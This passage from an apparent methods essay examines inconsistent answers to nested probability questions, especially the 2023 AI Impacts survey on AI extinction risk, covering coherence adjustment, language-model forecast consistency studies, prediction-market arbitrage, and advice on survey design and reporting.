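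Adjustment reduced the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

These gains look less impressive when compared with the gains from adjusting random numbers. Mandel and colleagues also simulated random answers between 0% and 100%, and adjustment cut the error in those answers by 36%, from 33 to 21 points. So most of the benefit came from forcing the total down to 100%, which helps anyone whose four answers add up to far more than that. The extinction questions have no fixed total, so there is no reason to expect adjustment to cut the error in their answers by a third.

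#### Why coherent people may know more

Karvetski and colleagues (2013) tested the method on general knowledge in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. Their 58 students estimated the probability that related statements were true, on 60 topics. For example, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two.

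Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these data. They adjusted all the answers first, so any further gain had to come from the weights. In the best case, with simulated groups of 100 people and a formula that gave nearly all the weight to the most coherent members, coherence weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weighting.

Coherence weighting worked better when students saw the related statements far apart. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer will be coherent without trying, while people who are guessing will have forgotten their earlier guesses. If the statements come one after another, guessers can make their probabilities add up, so coherence no longer indicates knowledge.

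Weights based on students' coherence on other topics helped little, and hardly at all when related statements were presented together. This suggests that coherence mainly indicates who knows a particular answer. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, are more hopeful that coherence reflects a general skill. They have developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Superforecasters do tend to be more coherent than other forecasters.

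I expect coherence weighting to help less with extinction risk than these results suggest, because nobody knows the answer the way some students know who landed on the moon first. Strong coherence weights also tend to favour people who are coherent and certain. A researcher who enters 0% for every question is perfectly coherent, even if they gave the questions little thought.

### Language models and prediction markets

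Coherence is easy to study in language models because researchers can ask the same model thousands of related questions in separate conversations. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules of probability, including monotonicity.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, violated monotonicity in 27% of the pairs built from prediction-platform questions and 18% of those built from news articles. These counts include only reversals at least roughly as bad as giving two opposing parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The reversal by the respondent who says 10% and 5% would be just too small to count.

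Paleka and colleagues then compared the average size of each model's violations of each rule with the accuracy of its forecasts. For monotonicity, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was about 0.5 on the platform questions and 0.2 to 0.3 on the news questions (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Monotonicity violations predicted forecasting error no better than error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Violations found by checks on conditional probabilities had much stronger correlations with forecasting error, at around 0.7 to 0.9.

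Correcting inconsistencies was less useful than detecting them. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the other rules made them more consistent with those rules but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

Newer models still make the same mistakes. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and in a separate chat an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts about stock returns. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase that profit tenfold.

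However, most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on keeping the probabilities of nested outcomes in order. That test compares outcomes of a single event, which may be easier to keep consistent than answers from separate chats, much as people do better when they see both Linda statements.

Estimates that strongly contradict each other seem to be less accurate. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' overall probabilities matched the weighted averages of their conditional ones, mostly on problems with exact answers. In every model, the answers with large mismatches were less accurate. A small mismatch does not guarantee accuracy, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. *Probability Contracts* (2026) therefore measures the error common to a model's answers separately from the disagreement between them.

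#### Using the reasons behind the numbers

Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ways to repair incoherent forecasts. They took 1,587 real forecasting questions, generated related ones such as opposites and nested versions, and had GPT-5.1 answer each separately. They then compared the Brier scores of several repairs on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
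|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model reads the forecasts and the reasons for them | −9.3% | −83% |

Coherent adjustment removed every contradiction and improved accuracy slightly. The theorem didn't guarantee this improvement, because it applies to the total error on all the questions, and this test left out the generated ones. An untrained model also removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The trained model left some contradictions but had the best score. When the researchers withheld the reasons from the trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.7%, about the same as simple adjustment.

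The AI Impacts survey data consist of numbers without respondents' reasons, so an analyst can do little more than what the first row of the table describes.

#### When market prices are out of order

When prices in related prediction markets don't fit together, a trader can buy a combination of bets that is certain to pay out more than it costs. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes this opportunity for two Polymarket markets, one on who wins a state's election and one on the winning margin. Such trades push the prices back towards coherence without anyone calculating an adjustment.

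Two prices can appear to conflict even when no trader could have profited from the difference. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) compares bets on which basketball team wins with bets on its margin. The two markets almost never update at the same instant, so the study combines their records into a single timeline to check whether a trader could have bought both bets at the recorded prices.

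Payout delays can also make market prices for nested deadlines look inconsistent. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that bets with delayed payouts trade at a discount that depends on how long traders must wait. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within a year and a 15% chance within 20 years, and each $100 ticket pays out only at its deadline. At 4% interest, the one-year ticket is worth $9.62 today and the 20-year ticket $6.85. The longer deadline has the lower price even though the probabilities are coherent. An analyst should correct for the delay before treating such prices as a contradiction.

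### When the wording is to blame

The main objection to coherent adjustment is that it can spread an error from one estimate to another. Suppose the general question's mean of 16.2% is right, but a vivid story raised the control question's mean from a correct 14% to 19.4%. Merging the two at 17.3% leaves the control figure 3.3 points too high and makes the general figure 1.1 points too high. The total squared error falls from 29 to 12, but someone who wanted the general risk now has a worse estimate. Yuan and colleagues describe this as "stealing" strength from one forecast to give it to another.

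The opposite mistake is just as possible. If the control question reminded people of a real danger, its 19.4% might be right, and the right answer to the general question might be 21%. Merging the two figures at 17.3% would then move the general figure in the right direction but leave it 3.7 points too low, and would make the control figure 2.1 points too low. The truth is not near 17.3% in either case.

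Merging makes most sense when the contradiction comes from random noise, since noise is as likely to push one number up as the other down. In 2023, chance alone would rarely have produced a gap as large as 3.2 points. The precision-weighted mean of 17.1% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, but this excludes any effect of the wording.

An analyst can include the effect of wording in the weights. Suppose the wording might have shifted the control mean by about 3 points in either direction, but the general question is trustworthy. Adding this uncertainty to the control group's sampling error lowers the merged figure to 16.3%. If the general question is equally doubtful, the merged figure is 17.7%. The analyst's opinion of the wording therefore matters more than whether the weights are based on the number of respondents or on precision.

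A reasonable rule has three parts:

- Adjust the numbers if the questions are clearly nested and the reversal is small enough to come from chance, rounding or carelessness.
- Discard one question if separate evidence, such as a test in which respondents sort cases, shows that many people misread it. An inconvenient mean isn't enough.
- Report both numbers unadjusted if the reversal is too large for chance and there is no good evidence about which question is at fault.

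The respondent who says 10% and 5% falls under the first part if it's too late to ask what they meant. The 2023 general and control questions currently fall under the third. Their means should stay at 16.2% and 19.4%. A calculation that needs coherent inputs can use 17.1% or 17.3% for both, as long as it also shows the result with 16.2% for the general risk. If a sorting test showed that many researchers had assumed the loss of control, the control question would move to the second part, and the general risk would again be based on the other two groups.

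## Designing the questions and reporting the results

The 2023 data can't show why the control question's mean (19.4%) was higher than the general question's (16.2%), because nobody answered both questions or explained how they read them. A new survey could collect this information at little extra cost.

The easiest step is to run a sorting test before the survey starts. AI Impacts tests its questions by interviewing people as they take the survey and say aloud what they think each question means. A sorting test would fit well in these interviews, because the designer can still change the wording if several people don't see the control question as part of the general one.

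### Who should see which version

A split sample shows how the wording affects people who see only one version. It also saves respondents time. AI Impacts sends most of its questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so the survey can include far more questions than one person would answer. Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, and they offered $50 for taking it.

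The drawback is that AI researchers disagree so much that the groups have to be large. In 2023, 1,982 people answered either the general or the control question, and the difference between the two means still had a standard error of 1.2 points. If the same people answer both questions, the disagreement between optimists and pessimists mostly cancels out. About 175 people would give the same precision if the correlation between each person's two answers were 0.8 (1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly), and about 430 if it were 0.5.

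But those 175 people would see the general question before answering the control question, which could change their answers. Someone who has just entered 10% for the general question may start from that number and give 8% to the control question because it looks like part of the first. They might have said 20% if they had seen the control question alone. The same-respondent design therefore finds contradictions within one person's answers, but it also prevents some by making the connection between the questions obvious.

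Asking the versions of a question far apart in time weakens this effect, but some respondents drop out. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 129 people at Harvard answered before the event and 113 answered after it. Only 89 answered both times, so nearly a third of the first group had no second answer to compare.

Combining the two designs avoids most of these problems. Each respondent gets one version at random. A few hundred, also chosen at random, then get a second version on a later page and can change their first answer. The software should save every answer, including the ones that people change.

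| Design | What it can detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample | Effect of wording on people who see one version | Large groups, and no view of individual contradictions |
| Same respondents | Individual contradictions, and small gaps between versions | A longer survey, anchoring on the first answer, and answers that look more consistent than they would separately |
| Mixture | Both, and which answer people change when they see a conflict | A second question for some respondents, and a more complicated analysis |

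The mixture would be especially informative for the control question. If people who saw the general question first tend to raise their answer to it after reading about loss of control, the control question probably reminded them of something they had overlooked. If people who saw the control question first tend to lower their answer to that question instead, it probably led them to give a higher probability than they believe. Either result would show which answer respondents stand by, but would not prove which is closer to the truth.

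It also helps to ask everyone one related question before the versions diverge, so that researchers can check whether chance put more worried people in the control group. AI Impacts already does this by asking about long-run impact early and about extinction at the end.

### Nested questions about ordinary risks

Surveys of health and daily life have used nested questions for decades, often with people who have never worked with probabilities. *Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi* (Delavande and Kohler, 2009) describes a 2006 survey of more than 3,000 adults in rural Malawi, a fifth of whom had no schooling. Interviewers gave each person ten beans and explained that each bean placed on a plate stood for one chance in ten.

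To check that people understood, interviewers asked how likely they were to go to the market within two days, and then within two weeks. The beans from the first answer stayed on the plate, so nobody had to remember it. If someone took beans away for the longer period, the interviewer explained the mistake and invited them to answer again.

Only 19 of 3,221 people (0.6%) gave the broader event a lower probability than the narrower one. Repeated answers don't explain the low rate, because only about 6% of people gave the same answer to both questions, and the average rose from 39% for the narrower event to 67% for the broader one. Interviewers then asked about the chance of dying within one, five and ten years, this time telling people to add beans for each longer period. The violation rate was 1.4%, and Delavande and Kohler acknowledge that the design helped keep it low.

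The 0.6% may count only the contradictions that remained after interviewers had explained them, so it may understate how often people contradict themselves without that help. But people in India also handled the market question well. Maffioli and Mohanan (2018), in *Touching beliefs*, asked it of 300 adults in rural Uttar Pradesh, a third of whom had no schooling, and report that they clearly understood nested outcomes. Half answered with 20 beans and half with a tablet slider that started at 0%.

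Consistent answers can also be badly wrong. On average, the Malawian respondents gave themselves a 39% chance of dying within five years and a 58% chance within ten. Delavande and Kohler compared these answers with life tables and found them far too pessimistic.

The US Health and Retirement Study asks older Americans how likely they are to live to a given age. The later age should get the lower probability, because everyone who reaches 85 has also reached 75. According to Delavande and Kohler's review of earlier research, answers vary sensibly with smoking, change after a new illness and help predict who dies. Only 2% of people didn't answer. Yet half of the 227 respondents aged 64 or 65 in 1992 gave 0%, 50% or 100% as their chance of living to 75.

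Rounding can hide the difference between answers for successive ages. Someone who believes they have a 56% chance of living to 75 and a 46% chance of living to 80 may say 50% for both, and those answers would pass a check for contradictions. Researchers should therefore count equal answers as well as those that give a higher chance of reaching the older age.

These modules take time. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India whose expectations questions took five minutes on average. The organisers gave them to a random third of respondents, a compromise much like the mixture above.

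### When someone's answers conflict

When people gave a longer period a lower probability than a shorter one, the Malawi interviewers told them "you should have added beans to the plate". This assumes that the answer for the longer period is the wrong one, which is harmless for a trip to the market. But if an AI researcher gave 20% to the control question and 15% to the general one, a similar prompt would push them to raise the general answer to 20%, when they might have preferred to lower the control answer.

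A neutral prompt would show both answers, ask whether the person meant to give the general question a lower probability, and let them change either answer or keep both and explain why. Those who keep both probably don't see the questions as nested, and their explanations would show how they interpreted "cause".

Some surveys prevent respondents from giving contradictory answers. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, experts estimated how many young leukaemia patients would be alive two, three, four and five years after a new treatment. They used a slider that didn't allow illogical values. This restriction makes sense when the analyst needs a usable survival curve and nobody doubts that the questions are nested. It would be a mistake for the general and control questions, because it would force an answer on respondents who had a coherent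 reason to disagree.

Deleting contradictory answers also hides inconsistency in the published data. Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers that gave an AI milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one. These were 3% of answer sets but came from about 200 of 2,752 respondents, or roughly 7%. The deletions are reasonable for a forecast of dates, but anyone who wants to study consistency needs the original answers.

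### Asking for pieces instead of totals

Some people who answered the milestone questions may have divided 100% among the periods instead of giving cumulative probabilities. Grace and colleagues also dropped 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, from 67 people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. For example, someone might answer 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years. These numbers rise, so a check for falling probabilities would accept them. But the person may mean 20% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 50% for the next thirty years, which would make their cumulative probabilities 20%, 50% and 100%.

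A survey can avoid this by openly asking for the pieces:

1. What is the probability that the catastrophe happens within the next 100 years? (C)
2. Suppose it hasn't happened by then. What is the probability that it happens later? (R)

The total is E = C + (1 − C)R, as in the conversion between time windows. If someone answers 10% for C and 5% for R, their total is 14.5%. The total can't be lower than C or higher than 100%, so respondents can't give contradictory answers.

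The analyst should calculate each person's total before averaging. Suppose one person answers 2% to both questions, and another answers 60% and 50%. Their totals are 4% and 80%, with a mean of 42%. Putting the average answers, 31% and 26%, into the formula gives 49%. Using the averages overstates the mean total because the person who is more worried about this century is also more worried about later ones. The same pattern probably holds in most groups.

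Splitting a risk into parts may itself raise the total, because naming the parts tends to bring more reasons for worry to mind. Asking people to spread 100% over "this century", "later" and "never" can also raise it, because anyone with no firm view who divides the 100% evenly will give the catastrophe a total of 67%, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question.

Asking for the total first reduces both problems. Respondents give the probability that the catastrophe ever happens (E), then the probability that it happens within 100 years if it happens at all (S). The probability for this century is E × S, which can't exceed E. A person who answers 15% and 80% gives 12% to this century and 3% to later ones. Splitting no longer affects the total, but any error in the total carries over to both parts.

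A survey with enough respondents could randomly assign half of them to each order and compare the totals. If answers vary as much as they did in 2023, a survey with 1,000 people in each half would estimate the effect of splitting with a standard error of about one percentage point.

The same approach works for causes and outcomes. The control question could be split into one about AI catastrophes that involve a loss of control and one about those that don't, with the sum as the general risk. Splitting the outcome would show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Nobody knows this now, as Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ, because the extinction questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. She sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low, partly because some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind.

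### The answer format

A question's format can affect the answers far more than its scope. Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also ran an experiment with college graduates from the general public. Some participants first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this lowered estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

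Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for not reading the survey's 5% as a tiny number in disguise:

- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high answers, and it would be strange if these also stood for minuscule risks.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.
- Even if it is real, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
- If examples of rare events changed people's minds for good, those who think about AI risk a lot should have come across some and lowered their estimates. In fact they give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

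The first reason is good evidence that people who enter 5% don't mean one in a million. But it doesn't rule out that many people have no settled number and make one up to suit the format, in which case neither 5% nor 1 in 20 million would be their real view. The last reason is weaker than it looks because worried people are more likely to keep thinking about a risk, as Grace and colleagues note about a similar comparison. That could explain why, in 2023, the median on the extinction questions was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little.

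The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together. A follow-up could use four groups, testing percentages and "1 in X" answers each with and without examples. The examples should include common dangers as well as rare ones, since a list of only rare dangers suggests to respondents that the right answer is small.

Analysts who collect answers in the form "1 in X" should convert them to probabilities before averaging. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, their mean probability is about 5%, whereas averaging the two values of X gives 1 in 500,005.

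#### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Even question formats that look equivalent can produce different answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast for machines that can do every task reached 50% after 34 years when people gave probabilities for fixed years (837 people), and after 17 years when they gave years for fixed probabilities (875 people). Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

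A difference this large can reverse the order of nested questions even if every respondent is coherent. The group given fixed probabilities puts the chance that the machines will exist within 20 years above 50%, while the group given fixed years puts the chance within 30 years below 50%. If a survey had used fixed probabilities for the 20-year window and fixed years for the 30-year window, the narrower question would have received the higher probability.

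AI Impacts avoids this by randomly assigning each person one format for the whole survey and writing every milestone question in both formats. Researchers who can use only one format should at least use it for all the nested versions.

#### Ranges and steps

The Harvard survey had respondents choose one of seven ranges instead of giving their own number. The lowest ranges were "under 5%" and "5–20%", and the study counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would choose 5–20%, and the study would count that answer as 12.5%. It would count the answer of someone who thinks the risk is 10%, the median for the control question, the same way, so the difference between those two medians would disappear.

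The ranges also came with descriptions, and the lowest, "very unlikely or impossible", might deter someone who thinks the risk is 3% and takes it very seriously from choosing it. The added assumption that AI development goes unimpeded also makes the answer conditional. Asking a random half of respondents the question without that assumption would have measured its effect.

Using ten beans causes a similar problem for small risks, because the lowest answer above zero is 10%. Delavande and Kohler treat an empty plate as any probability below 5%. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* reports that later rounds of the Malawi survey let people break a peanut in half, which allows steps of 5%. Maffioli and Mohanan's slider allows steps of 1% but produced much the same distribution of answers as 20 beans, so finer steps may not change the distribution much when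 the events are fairly likely. For extinction, a box that accepts decimals is better than any of these, with a note that answers such as 0.01% are fine.

### What to report

A reader should be able to check any comparison between versions without asking for the data. A good report includes the following, in this order:

1. The exact wording of every version, with the differences marked, along with any assumption, the answer format and the place of the question in the survey.
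2. How the researchers assigned the versions, how many people they asked each one, and how many answered.
3. The mean, standard deviation and median for each version.
4. The share of answers at or above several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, stating whether each share includes the threshold itself.
5. Any pair of versions that is out of order, with the size of the gap and its standard error. If the same people answered both, the report also gives the number of contradictions before and after any prompt, and the number of equal answers.
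6. Any combined figure, with the versions it includes and the premises it needs.

The combined figure comes last because readers can't judge it without the rest. Researchers should choose which combined figure to report before they see the results, since the 2023 data support a floor of either 5% or 10% for the median, depending on which groups they use. AI Impacts preregistered its 2023 survey and analysis, and a preregistration is the natural place to record this choice.

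Here is how a report might summarise the 2023 results, with the full questions printed alongside:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% of those it contacted took part. Each respondent received one of three questions at random and entered a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first question gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no end date. Its 1,321 respondents gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and 47% of them gave at least 10%. The second question gave the same cause but set a limit of 100 years. Its 655 respondents gave a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%. The third question gave the cause as human inability to control advanced AI. Its 661 respondents gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of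 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%. The third mean is 3.2 points above the first (standard error 1.2) although the third question appears to be narrower, and we can't tell why from the survey. If the people asked about 100 years would have given at least as high a probability for all time, then at least half of the 1,976 people in the first two groups put the risk for all time at 5% or more.

Journalists have less space, but they can still name the average they use. The IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reported that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" and that the 100-year question had the same mean. Both figures are medians. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. The mistake matters to anyone estimating expected losses, which requires the mean. It also makes the average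 researcher appear to see no risk after the first 100 years.

The article also repeats the original paper's mistake of writing "greater than 10 percent" instead of "at least 10 percent". A corrected passage would be hardly any longer: "The median answer was 5%, both for all time and for the next 100 years. The means were 16% and 14%, because some researchers gave much higher numbers."
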